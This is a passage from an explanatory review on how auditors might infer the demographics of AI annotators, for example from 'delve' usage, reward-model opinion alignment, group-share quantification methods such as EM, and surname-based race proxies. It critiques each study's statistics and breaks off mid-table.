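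To find out whether people prefer such words, they had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts. They scored each version by adding up its words' percentage increases, then picked 30 pairs of similar length with a large difference in score. They recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained. Participants preferred the version with more of the marked words 52.4% of the time.

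The study had no comparison group from elsewhere, so Americans shown the same pairs might also have chosen the marked version 52.4% of the time or more. The result is therefore evidence about whether human feedback could spread these words, but not about where the annotators came from. Juzek and Ward leave open whether the cause is demographics or the task itself, since people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

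The experiment did not test "delve" either, because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing it or another well-known AI word after people had started to react against such words. In the pairs where the marked version contained "nuanced", the word that increased most in the model, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, so they may have disliked the word.

Even the overall preference is less certain than it looks. The main significance test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 and all the choices came from the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for this, but its reported test compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

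### Nigerian English in two generations of Llama

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) compares Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Between the two releases, in March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, an annotation platform run by the data company Scale AI. If Nigerians helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have moved towards Nigerian English during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot.

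Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer two standard sets of prompts, producing roughly 220,000 to 260,000 words each. The Nigerian reference text was the written part of the Nigerian collection in the International Corpus of English, which has about 400,000 words. The American text came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and was about 17 times as long.

For each text, Chooi counted how often every pair of neighbouring words occurred, then compared the texts using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the shares of each word pair in two texts, and M is the average of P and Q, the distance is

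JSD(P, Q) = √(½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M))

It is 0 for texts with identical shares and 1 for texts with no word pairs in common. A model's lean towards Nigerian English is then

Δ = JSD(model, American) − JSD(model, Nigerian)

and the difference-in-differences is

(Δ after − Δ before, for Llama 2) − (Δ after − Δ before, for Llama 3.1)

| Model | Distance from Nigerian text | Distance from American text | Δ |
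|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Δ rose by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and fell by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, so the difference-in-differences is 0.0049. In the table, Llama 2 moved away from both varieties, though less far from the Nigerian text, which contradicts Chooi's conclusion that it moved towards Nigerian English. The effect is also tiny compared with the distance of 0.6617 between the Nigerian and American texts, and Chooi gives no margin of error. Generating the answers several times would show how much the figure varies by chance.

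Both base models were already closer to the Nigerian text before any annotator had judged their answers. One likely reason is that the two reference collections contain different kinds of writing, which Chooi acknowledges as a limitation. The word pairs that most connected Llama 3.1 with the American text included "I was", "do you" and "and then", which are common in stories and casual conversation anywhere. Those connecting Llama 2 with the Nigerian text included "it is" and "is not", while the American list had "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi links this to the formal English that Nigerian schools teach, but a collection with more official or academic prose from any country would also have fewer contractions.

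The counts of "delve" are too small to support a conclusion, as Chooi says. The word appeared five times in the Nigerian text and 22 times in the much longer American text, so its rate per word was about four times as high in the Nigerian text. Post-training raised the count from one to seven in Llama 2 and from two to 12 in Llama 3.1. Chooi notes that the rate rose eightfold in Llama 2 and only sixfold in Llama 3.1. If the Llama 2 base model had used the word twice instead of once, its rate would have risen only fourfold. Llama 3.1, supposedly trained without Nigerians, also used "delve" more often than Llama 2 did.

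### Were the annotators the only difference?

The comparison works only if post-training with the same annotators would have changed both models in the same way. Chooi chose two models from one company, released a year apart, to make this more plausible, and the nearly identical results for the base models suggest that pretraining did not cause the difference. But Meta may still have changed the example answers, the instructions to annotators or the style it wanted between the two models. The models also differ in size, with 13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 8 billion for Llama 3.1.

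The annotators' identity is also uncertain. Chooi calls it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, partly because Meta later bought 49% of the company, but using Scale AI would not show that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Meta could also have trained Llama 3.1 on feedback collected before March 2024. Kenyans and Pakistanis lost access at the same time as Nigerians, so even a real effect of the shutdown could not be attributed to Nigerians alone.

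Chooi suggests repeating the analysis with Kenyan and Philippine English, because the shutdown affected Kenya but not the Philippines. If Llama 2 leaned towards Kenyan but not Philippine English, that would strengthen the case for an annotator effect. If it leaned equally towards both, a general shift towards formal writing would be a better explanation.

The Kenyan writer marcusolang offers another reason why chatbots might sound African. Kenyan pupils learned formal, structured English for high-stakes exams, in a tradition inherited from the British Empire. Language models learned from huge amounts of formal text, such as old books, academic papers and legal documents. The resemblance could therefore come from learning similar kinds of prose, even if no Kenyan judged the models' answers. Pretraining alone does not explain why a model's style changes afterwards, but annotators from any country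 could have brought out a style the model had already learned by rewarding an authoritative tone.

### Whose opinions a model matches

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from American opinion polls and used it to compare language models' views with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' views differed from the groups' about as much as Democrats' views differ from Republicans' on climate change. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of widowed people and those over 65 particularly poorly. These results describe the models of early 2023.

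*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applies the idea to seven reward models, which should be closer to the annotators because their job is to predict preferences. Elle gave each reward model a survey question with each possible answer and recorded the scores. To turn these into something like a poll result, Elle assigned each answer the share

share of answer c = e^r(c) / (sum of e^r over all answers)

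where r(c) is the answer's score. For questions whose answers form a scale, the match with a group is the average over questions of

1 − d / (N − 1)

where N is the number of answers and d is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that responses would have to move to make the two distributions the same. A perfect match scores 1.

A model can do well on this measure without favoring any answer. Suppose one group's answers to a four-option question split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and another group's split the opposite way. The two groups match each other at 0.67. A reward model that scores every answer equally gives each a 25% share and matches both groups at 0.83. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns of the same problem with base models, whose spread-out predictions overlap with part of any group's answers. This complicates comparisons before and after instruction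 tuning, because tuned models tend to concentrate on one or two answers.

The size of a reward model's scores also affects how closely they match a group. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 match the first group at 0.84. Halving them raises the match to 0.97 without changing the ranking of the answers.

Elle found that the match depended far more on the choice of reward model than on the choice of demographic group. For PRISM participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the model, using a different distance measure for questions without a scale. The order of the groups varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

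The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. One explanation is that some groups are more divided, so their answers are closer to those of a model with weak preferences. This would also fit Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views matched poorly. It is less likely that Southerners with less formal education did the annotation, because most annotators in the better-documented datasets have a degree.

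At least two of the seven reward models, UltraRM and Starling, came from projects that used AI feedback. If models with different sources of feedback rank the groups similarly, the cause may be something they share, such as their pretraining text. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found a similar agreement among eight leading reward models. Nemotron's average scores across groups correlated above 0.8 with those of five of the other seven models. The paper suggests that similar training data and algorithms may be responsible.

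*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also found that reward models agree with some groups much more than others, across nine traits including age, gender and ethnicity. It names uneven annotator pools and biases in society as possible sources of bias. A gap in agreement alone is not enough to distinguish between the two.

Results can also change with the test. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with human annotators in content moderation. On the dataset that the human annotators had labelled, the groups closest to the models differed from model to model. On other datasets, the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. An auditor relying on word choice might conclude that Africans trained a model, while one relying on these judgements might conclude that they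 did not.

### How the base model can reverse the answer

The base model is a particular problem because identical feedback can change two models in opposite directions. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and from Google's Gemma with the same preference data and settings. They asked value-laden questions, such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the scores for words about individual achievement, such as "success", with those for words about relationships, such as "friends".

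The Llama reward model ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma model did, and the Gemma model ranked relationship words higher. The two moved closer together during training on about 77,000 preferences. Between an early checkpoint and the end of training, achievement words rose most in the Gemma model and relationship words rose most in the Llama model. An auditor who looked only at how one model changed might infer that the annotators valued achievement if that model was Gemma, or relationships if it was Llama, although both models learned from the same preferences.

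More data sometimes reduced the problem. With another preference dataset, the gap between models built on Llama and Gemma had mostly disappeared by around 100,000 comparisons, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another team trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with a method that preserves more of the original model, and a large gap remained between them even after more than 630,000 comparisons. An auditor should therefore compare a model only with others built on the same base.

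### Other causes of the same change

Annotators' instructions can give a model a style that has nothing to do with the annotators' background. If a developer asks for a professional tone, annotators in Texas and Lagos may both choose answers without contractions. An auditor might then attribute the model's formality to Nigerian schooling. An archived copy of the instructions would help the auditor check for this, although annotators may not have followed them closely.

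Pay and time pressure can also affect annotators' choices. Annotators paid per comparison have an incentive to skim, and may pick whichever answer sounds more learned. Juzek and Ward point out that ethical research cannot easily reproduce the stress and low pay of some annotation work. Their participants earned about $15 an hour, so they may have chosen differently from people from the same countries working under worse conditions.

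A model can also pick up a style from another company's model. If a developer fine-tunes its model on ChatGPT's answers, the model may start using "delve" even if the developer never hired an annotator. The word would then be, at most, a clue to who ChatGPT's annotators were. Juzek and Ward (2024) found that the Llama 2 base model had slightly more difficulty predicting abstracts written by ChatGPT than those written by people, while the chat version found ChatGPT's easier to predict. Annotators with similar tastes could have caused this, but so could similar instructions or training on similar AI-written text.

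### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of annotators, researchers need to keep the base model and training procedure fixed and vary only the population that provides the feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

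Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on ratings from White instead of Black participants raised it by 0.046. None of these differences appeared in the quality the models had not been trained on.

Black and conservative participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings produced less emotionally aware answers, possibly because lenient ratings give a model less pressure to improve. An auditor who matched the finished model to the group with the most similar scores could therefore pick the wrong group.

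Other decisions had larger effects than the annotators' gender did. The table compares their effects on toxicity.

| What Ali and colleagues changed | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point ratings instead of yes or no | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept instead of the majority view | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO, another training method | 0.139 |
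| Every rating kept instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. Using only unanimous ratings also left much less data. Still, an auditor who saw a small drop in toxicity could not tell whether the developer had hired more women or used a finer rating scale.

A direct test of the "delve" theory would need Nigerian and American annotators, and could proceed as follows:

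1. Give both groups the same pairs of answers, instructions, interface and time limits, with pay that creates similar incentives in each country.
2. Collect equal numbers of judgements, and check whether the groups' choices differ before training anything.
3. Train the same base model on each group's judgements several times, changing only the random seed.
4. Mix the annotators together, split them at random into two groups, and train models on those as well.
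5. Compare word use and opinions on new prompts, using measures chosen in advance.

The random split shows how much models differ when their annotators do not differ in nationality. To measure the effect of instructions too, the researchers could instruct half of each group to favor formal answers and the other half to favor casual ones. If the instructions changed the models more than nationality did, a formal style would be poor evidence that the annotators were Nigerian.

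The second step alone would fill the gap in Juzek and Ward's study, and it is relatively cheap. If Nigerians chose the marked version 52.4% of the time and Americans 50%, a study would need about 6,800 independent choices from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person made 20 choices, with a correlation of 0.05 between any two choices by the same person, the study would need roughly 660 people per group.

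Even if the two sets of models differed, researchers would need to test whether an auditor could identify the annotators from a model. They could hide which group had trained each model and ask the auditor to guess. Success would show that the method can tell Nigerian from American annotators when those are the only possibilities. The method might still fail to recognise Kenyans, or to estimate each group's share of a mixed workforce, where different combinations of groups can produce the same change.

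## Turning individual guesses into a group share

A demographic text classifier labels one annotator at a time, but an auditor usually wants the share of annotators who belong to a group. Counting the labels can give a badly wrong share even when most of them are right. Quantification methods correct the count using error rates measured on people who reported their own traits. The accuracy of the corrected share depends on those error rates also holding for the annotators in the audit.

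### Why counting labels gives the wrong share

Zaman and Garimella's published figures show exactly how many gender labels were wrong in the donated ChatGPT histories.

| | Labelled women | Labelled men | No usable label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |
| Everyone | 237 | 788 | 32 | 1,057 |

Counting the labels gives 22% women instead of the true 34%, because the model missed 179 women and labeled only 56 men as women. With the same error rates, these mistakes would cancel out if about 14% of the workforce were women. The count would be too low if the share were larger and too high if it were smaller.

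A classifier with high accuracy can still get a group's share wrong. If 5% of a workforce were women, a classifier that called everyone a man would be 95% accurate but would estimate that there were no women.

### Correcting the share of one group

Let p be the true share of women and c the share of annotators labelled as women. R is the classifier's recall for women, and F is its false-positive rate, the share of men whom it labels as women. The calculation is the same as for estimating a mix of annotators from their choices, with labels in place of choices:

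c = R·p + F·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (c − F) / (R − F)

González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this correction adjusted classify and count.

In the donated histories, R is 181/360, or 50.3%, F is 56/697, or 8.0%, and c is 22.4%. The formula gives 14.4/42.2, or 34%, which is the true share. It had to give the right answer because the error rates came from the same people, so the match isn't evidence that the method works. An auditor would have to apply these error rates to different people.

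Suppose the model labelled 22.4% of another workforce as women. The table shows the corrected share under different error rates.

| Recall for women | If 3% of men are labelled women | If 8% of men are labelled women |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 45% |
| 50% | 41% | 34% |
| 70% | 29% | 23% |

The same labels could therefore come from a mostly female or a mostly male workforce. If recall were 70% rather than 50%, the raw share of 22% would be almost right, and correcting it to 34% would make the estimate worse.

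Error rates from a whole study can also make the estimate for a subgroup within it worse. Zaman and Garimella report separate results for 212 Indian users, of whom 38 (18%) were women. Their precision and recall figures imply that the model labelled 25 of the 212 (12%) as women. Correcting this with the error rates for all 1,057 users gives 9%, which is further from the truth. Recall was about the same as in the full group, but the model mislabelled only five of the 174 Indian men (3%), compared with 8% of men in the full group. If the true rate for Indian men were 8%, five or fewer mistakes would occur less than 1% of the time. Even this comparison favours the correction, because the overall error rates include the Indian users.

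### When the classifier barely separates the groups

The correction divides by R − F, so it magnifies errors in c when recall (R) is close to the false-positive rate (F). The table assumes 1,000 annotators, 34% of them women, and a false-positive rate of 8%. The middle column assumes the error rates are known exactly, so its margin includes only the random variation in which annotators the classifier labels correctly.

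| Recall | 95% margin for the corrected share | Error if the false-positive rate is really 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±2 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | ±5 points | 1.6 points |
| 20% | ±17 points | 5.5 points |
| 10% | ±87 points | 33 points |

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the error rates too. If those estimates came from a reference group of 100 people, 34 of them women, the margin of error at 50% recall would grow from about 5 points to about 18. Labelling more of the undocumented annotators would do little to reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small size of the reference group.

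As with estimates from choices, the formula can give impossible answers, such as a negative share. The usual fix is to report 0% instead, but this hides a sign that the error rates may be wrong or the estimate too noisy. González and colleagues examined the 100 worst errors from the formula in one of their experiments. In 46 of them, R − F was below 0.05, and 36 involved replacing an impossible answer with 0% or 100%.

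### Several groups

With more than two groups, the auditor needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to members of each group. The numbers in this example are invented.

| True country | Labelled US | Labelled Nigeria | Labelled India |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| India | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Suppose the classifier labels 34% of the annotators as American, 21% as Nigerian and 45% as Indian. Only Nigerians get the Nigerian label, and 70% of them do, so their true share is 21/70, or 30%. The other 70% of the annotators are American or Indian. If u is the American share, the American labels add up to

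0.9·u + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.7 − u) = 0.34

This gives u = 20%, which leaves 50% for India. Counting labels would have overstated the American share by 14 points.

In general, the observed shares equal the confusion matrix times the true shares, and software solves the equations for all groups at once. As with choices, the equations have no single solution if one group's pattern of labels is a mixture of the others'. When two groups' patterns are similar, small errors in the matrix can produce large errors in the estimated shares.

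Correcting each group separately, with everyone else treated as one category, can give wrong shares because the false-positive rate depends on the mix of other groups. For example, the chance that a classifier mistakes a non-Pakistani for a Pakistani depends on whether the non-Pakistanis are mostly Indians or mostly Brazilians. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) warn against correcting groups separately for the same reason in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*.

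A group that the classifier never recognises, such as people aged 45 or over in the donated histories, is a bigger problem. If a classifier never uses the label "45 or over", R and F are both zero, and the two-group formula becomes 0/0. The confusion matrix doesn't help either, because four age groups leave three unknown shares, and the three remaining labels supply only two independent numbers. Many different age mixes would produce the same label shares. The auditor could merge everyone over 35 into one group, but would learn nothing about how many of them were over 45.

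### Using probabilities instead of labels

Some classifiers give each annotator a probability of belonging to a group. The auditor can average these probabilities to estimate the group's share. A person with a 30% chance of being over 45 would never get that label, but their probability still counts toward the average.

The average probability tends to lean towards the mix in the classifier's training data. Suppose half the people in that data are women, and the classifier is certain and correct about half the annotators but has no information about the others. It gives each of those others a 50% chance of being a woman. If 10% of the annotators are women, the average probability is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%, or 30%.

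One solution is to apply the earlier correction to average probabilities. In this example, women in the reference data get an average probability of 75% and men get 25%, so the corrected share is (30 − 25)/(75 − 25), or 10%.

Expectation-maximisation (EM) reaches the same answer by repeatedly updating the probabilities. Marco Saerens and colleagues introduced this version of the method in 2002. It works as follows:

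1. Take the group shares in the training data as the current estimate.
2. For each annotator, multiply each group's original probability by the group's current estimated share divided by its share in the training data. Rescale the results to add up to 100%.
3. Average the new probabilities across annotators to get a new estimate of the shares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

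In the example, the estimated share of women falls from 50% to 30%, then 20%, 15% and 12.5%, and eventually settles at 10%. The people whose text was informative keep their labels, which gradually lower the estimate for everyone else.

EM needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that in data like the training data, about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of being women should be women. A language model's stated confidence may not be calibrated, as Lee's test with the exam answers showed. The model that labelled the donated histories gave no probabilities, so the published results would not be enough to run EM.

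### Experiments on fairness without demographic records

Fabris and colleagues tested these methods on a related problem. A bank may want to know whether its software approves men more often than women, even though it hasn't recorded its customers' sex. They assumed the bank had a smaller auxiliary dataset that included people's sex. They used it to estimate the share of women among approved customers and among rejected customers, then calculated the difference in approval rates.

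The study used three datasets: 45,222 people from a 1994 US population survey, 5,278 criminal defendants in Florida, and 30,000 customers of a Taiwanese bank. The trait to estimate was race for the defendants and sex for the others. Each dataset was split into three parts, one to train the decision software, one as the auxiliary data, and one for the audit. Five experiments changed the size or make-up of one part at a time.

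The table gives average errors for the US survey, in percentage points. These are errors in the estimated difference between men's and women's rates of favorable decisions, not in the share of women. The last column shows the errors from assuming that the audited data had the same mix as the auxiliary data.

| What the researchers changed | Counting labels | Summed probabilities | Corrected counts | EM | Assuming the same mix |
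|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of men and women in the audited data | 38.2 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 39.7 |
| Mix of men and women in the auxiliary data | 23.0 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 29.5 |
| Size of the auxiliary data | 12.0 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Who was in the decision software's training data | 11.2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Outcomes recorded in that training data | 15.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

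The first two rows are the most relevant to an auditor, because a workforce nobody documented may have a very different mix from any reference group. Counting labels and summing probabilities both failed badly there, while EM did best. In the other three rows, the auxiliary and audited data had the same mix, so assuming no difference was nearly perfect and summing probabilities also looked excellent.

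Corrected counts were unreliable with little auxiliary data. When the researchers varied the ratio of men to women in an auxiliary sample of 1,000 people, the estimated difference in rates ranged from −100 to +100 percentage points, while the true difference was about 30. At the extremes, the sample had too few people of one sex to measure the method's error rate for that sex well.

The method also struggled when the available information was a poor predictor of the trait. For the defendants, the classifier guessed race from six facts, such as age and number of previous offences. When the racial mix of the audited data changed, the average error was 54 points with counted labels, 50 with corrected counts and 17 with EM. Short prompts may also be poor predictors of their authors' traits.

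EM's advantage depended partly on the classifier. On the bank data with a changed auxiliary mix, EM's error rose from 17 points to more than 44 when Fabris and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a support vector machine. Poorly calibrated probabilities are a likely reason.

These experiments changed the mix by sampling people at random within each group, so the people in a group still looked alike in the auxiliary and audited data. A further test broke this condition by using one set of error rates for everyone, whereas the main method used separate rates for people the software approved and people it rejected. EM and the probability-based correction then sometimes did worse than counting labels, because approved women differed from rejected women and the overall error rates fitted neither. An auditor comparing the share of women among annotators of coding and travel prompts would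 face the same problem, and should measure error rates separately for each kind of prompt.

### Newer methods

González and colleagues got similar results when estimating the share of Amazon reviews that were positive. When that share differed by about 50 points between the training and test data, counting labels gave an average error of 17 points, corrected counts 9 and EM less than 3. They also tested other kinds of change, and no method worked well for all of them.

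Since then, researchers have mostly worked on getting more information out of the classifier's probabilities. Igiraneza and colleagues sort people in the reference data into eight equal bins by their predicted probability of belonging to a group. Their method estimates how members and non-members are spread across the bins, then finds the group share that best reproduces the spread in the new data. Its intervals account for uncertainty from both datasets. In simulations, its 90% intervals were narrower than those of competing methods and still contained the true share often enough, provided the classifier scored a random member above a random non-member at least 86% of the time. A classifier guessing gender from PRISM conversations would probably fall well short of 86%.

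Equal-sized bins also protected the method against a classifier that consistently overstated the probability of one group. That could be useful with overconfident language models, but the method handles only two groups.

Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, estimate the shares of many groups at once. They estimate how the classifier's full set of probabilities is distributed within each group, then look for the mix of groups that makes the new data most likely. Their method was competitive with the best existing ones across 42 datasets with two to 100 categories, and it can give a range for each share. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a method that consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, respectively.

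These improvements may matter less to an auditor than they appear to. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that researchers have tested most quantification methods on data where only the group shares change. Annotators in two datasets usually differ in other ways too, and a narrower interval doesn't account for those differences.

### The transport assumption for error rates

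All the corrections above assume that, within each group, the classifier behaves the same way in the reference data and in the audited data:

P(output | group) in the reference data = P(output | group) in the audited data

The group shares can differ by any amount. Corrected counts use only the classifier's labels, so its recall and false-positive rate must stay the same. If a method uses the classifier's probabilities, the whole distribution of those probabilities within each group must stay the same. Igiraneza and colleagues call this the weak prior probability shift assumption. The stronger version requires all the classifier's inputs, such as the words people use, to have the same distribution within each group.

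Several kinds of change can violate the assumption:

- Everyone's writing may change. González and colleagues give the example of Twitter doubling its length limit from 140 to 280 characters. New instructions, spell-checkers or AI writing tools could have a similar effect on annotators.
- The mix of people within a group may change, such as the share of women who write mostly about code.
- The definition of the group may change, for example if only one of the datasets has a non-binary category.
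- The auditor may have less text per person. For Pakistanis in Zaman and Garimella's study, correcting labels from the first quarter of each history with the recall from full histories would turn a true share of 18% into about 14%, if false positives were equally rare.
- The auditor may change the classifier, its prompt or its rules for abstaining.

Changes in the makeup of a group are especially easy to miss. Suppose half the women in the reference data write mostly about code, and the classifier identifies 30% of them as women, compared with 70% of the other women. Overall recall for women is 50%. In a coding project where 90% of the women write mostly about code, recall falls to 34%. If women are 34% of that workforce and the false-positive rate is still 8%, a correction that assumes 50% recall estimates their share at 21%. Measuring recall separately for each topic would fix the error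 if topic were the only difference.

Sometimes it is more realistic to assume the opposite, covariate shift, in which the texts change but the chance that a given text comes from a woman does not. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) suggests this could happen when researchers train an opinion classifier in one region and use it in another. Under covariate shift, summed probabilities give the right answer without correction as long as they are calibrated, and correcting them introduces an error.

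For example, suppose women write 10% of coding texts and 60% of travel texts in both datasets, and the classifier uses only the topic. The reference data are half coding and half travel, while the audited data are 60% coding and 40% travel. Summing the probabilities gives the correct share of women, 30%. The correction gives 17%, which is plausible, so the auditor might not notice the mistake. The auditor would need self-reports from some of the annotators to tell which estimate is right. If the audited data were 90% coding, the true share would be 15% and the correction would give −38%, an impossible value that would reveal the error.

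## Testing an estimate and reporting it

An estimate of who annotated a dataset is trustworthy only if the method has worked on datasets whose annotators are known. An auditor can test the method by hiding the annotators' self-reported demographics in such a dataset, estimating the group's composition, and comparing the two. Researchers have published almost no such tests on annotators. Most of the evidence about how proxies fail comes from American voter files, where analysts have long inferred race from surnames and addresses. If the auditor can still reach the annotators, asking a few hundred of them is usually better than using any proxy.

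### Hiding the demographics and recovering them

The test has five steps:

1. A colleague removes the self-reports from a documented dataset and keeps them.
2. The auditor writes down the method, including any prompt, the source of the error rates and the rule for calculating an interval. The error rates must come from a different dataset, because rates from the dataset under test would give the right answer automatically.
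3. The auditor estimates each group's share, with an interval.
4. The colleague returns the self-reports, and the auditor scores the estimate.
5. The auditor repeats the test on other datasets, on annotators recruited in other ways and on artificially changed mixes.

Testing on samples with different mixes of annotators matters because a useless method can look accurate on a balanced dataset. Women made up 47.9% of PRISM's participants, so a method that ignored the data and always estimated 50% would be wrong by only about two points. If the auditor drew samples of PRISM participants that were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% women, the same method would be wrong by 24 points on average.

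These samples are still an easier test than a real audit, because the women in every sample come from the same population and write in response to the same instructions. Only a test across datasets shows whether error rates carry over to a new one. Orlikowski and colleagues have converted five datasets to the same categories of age, gender, race and education, so an auditor could take response patterns from one and test them on another. The datasets usefully differ in how many annotators they have and how much each one rated. In one, 104 people judged the safety of about 350 conversations each, and in another, 1,481 people rated about 41 tweets each. The annotators rated texts by other people, so these datasets can test only methods based on annotators' choices.

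Petrova and colleagues collected 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons between AI answers from each of 22 demographic groups in the US and UK, enough to assemble many different mixes. One person could take part for several groups, so the auditor should sample people rather than comparisons to keep the same person from supplying both the reference rates and the test data.

The annotators for PRISM, POPQUORN and Petrova and colleagues' dataset all came from Prolific. A method that works on all three might still fail on a vendor's contractors, so at least one test should use a dataset whose annotators came from elsewhere, such as Community Alignment.

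### Scores and negative controls

The auditor should record the error for each group in percentage points, keeping the sign. If a method overestimates women by ten points in one test and underestimates them by ten in the next, its signed errors average zero, so the auditor should also report the average size of the errors, ignoring sign. Small groups need separate attention because a two-point error, which barely matters for a group that makes up half the annotators, could make a 3% group look like 1%.

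About 95 of every 100 95% confidence intervals should contain the true share. If only 70 do, the intervals are too narrow. The auditor should also report their width, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the true share. Tests on different samples from PRISM are not independent, because anything unusual about PRISM affects them all.

Intervals are often too narrow because they leave out the proxy's uncertainty. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that guesses about people's race are estimates with their own bias and variance. An auditor using a classifier can allow for the variance by resampling. They draw a new reference group at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the error rates. They then redraw the audited annotators in the same way and recalculate the share. After a thousand rounds, the middle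 95% of the results form the interval. The auditor should redraw whole people rather than single messages, because one person's messages resemble each other.

Negative controls are tests in which the right result is that there is nothing to find. Three are cheap to run:

- Shuffle the self-reports among the reference annotators. The classifier's recall and false-positive rate should become nearly equal, and the interval should widen to almost the full range. If it stays narrow, the estimate is coming from something other than the annotators' text.
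- Run the classifier on text without demographic clues, such as the models' answers or the neutral questions that Panda and colleagues wrote. If it attributes most of that text to men, a similar result on the annotators' prompts is not evidence that men wrote them.
- Split the annotators at random into two halves. The two estimates should agree within their margins.

### The missing tests on annotators

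No published study appears to have hidden the demographics of annotators, estimated the group shares and scored the estimates. Fabris and colleagues tested estimates of group shares under several kinds of change, but on census respondents, criminal defendants and bank customers. The studies that used annotators mostly scored guesses about individuals.

Jaggi and colleagues came closest to testing such an estimate. Their model guessed the gender of people rating toxic comments, and was right 63% of the time. At that accuracy, the estimated share of women in an evenly split workforce could be anywhere from 13% to 87%, depending on how many of the people the model mislabelled were women.

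Jaggi and colleagues also used their guesses in place of the real demographics when predicting how people would rate comments, and for most of their models this worked nearly as well. With the language model Mistral, predictions on a scale from 0 to 4 were off by an average of 0.70 points with guessed traits and 0.69 with real ones. But the average error was also 0.70 when the model received no demographics. Since even the real traits barely improved the predictions, wrong guesses did no harm, and the similar errors don't validate the guesses.

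### Race inferred from surnames and addresses

Proxies have a longer record in American lending, health and voting research. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two kinds of census data. For a racial group r, a surname s and an area g,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r's members who live in area g. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White, and an area is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the two shares for each group gives a ratio of 1.2 to 0.6, so someone with that surname in that area has a 67% chance of being Black.

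The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) give the counterexample that an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US.

Some states record voters' self-reported race, so estimates can be checked against it directly. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) labelled each of 1.85 million North Carolina voters with the most likely group, using a version of the method that also uses first names. The table gives results calculated from their counts.

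| Self-reported group | Share of the group found (recall) | Share of the group's labels that were right | True share of voters | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% | 66.9% | 70.6% |
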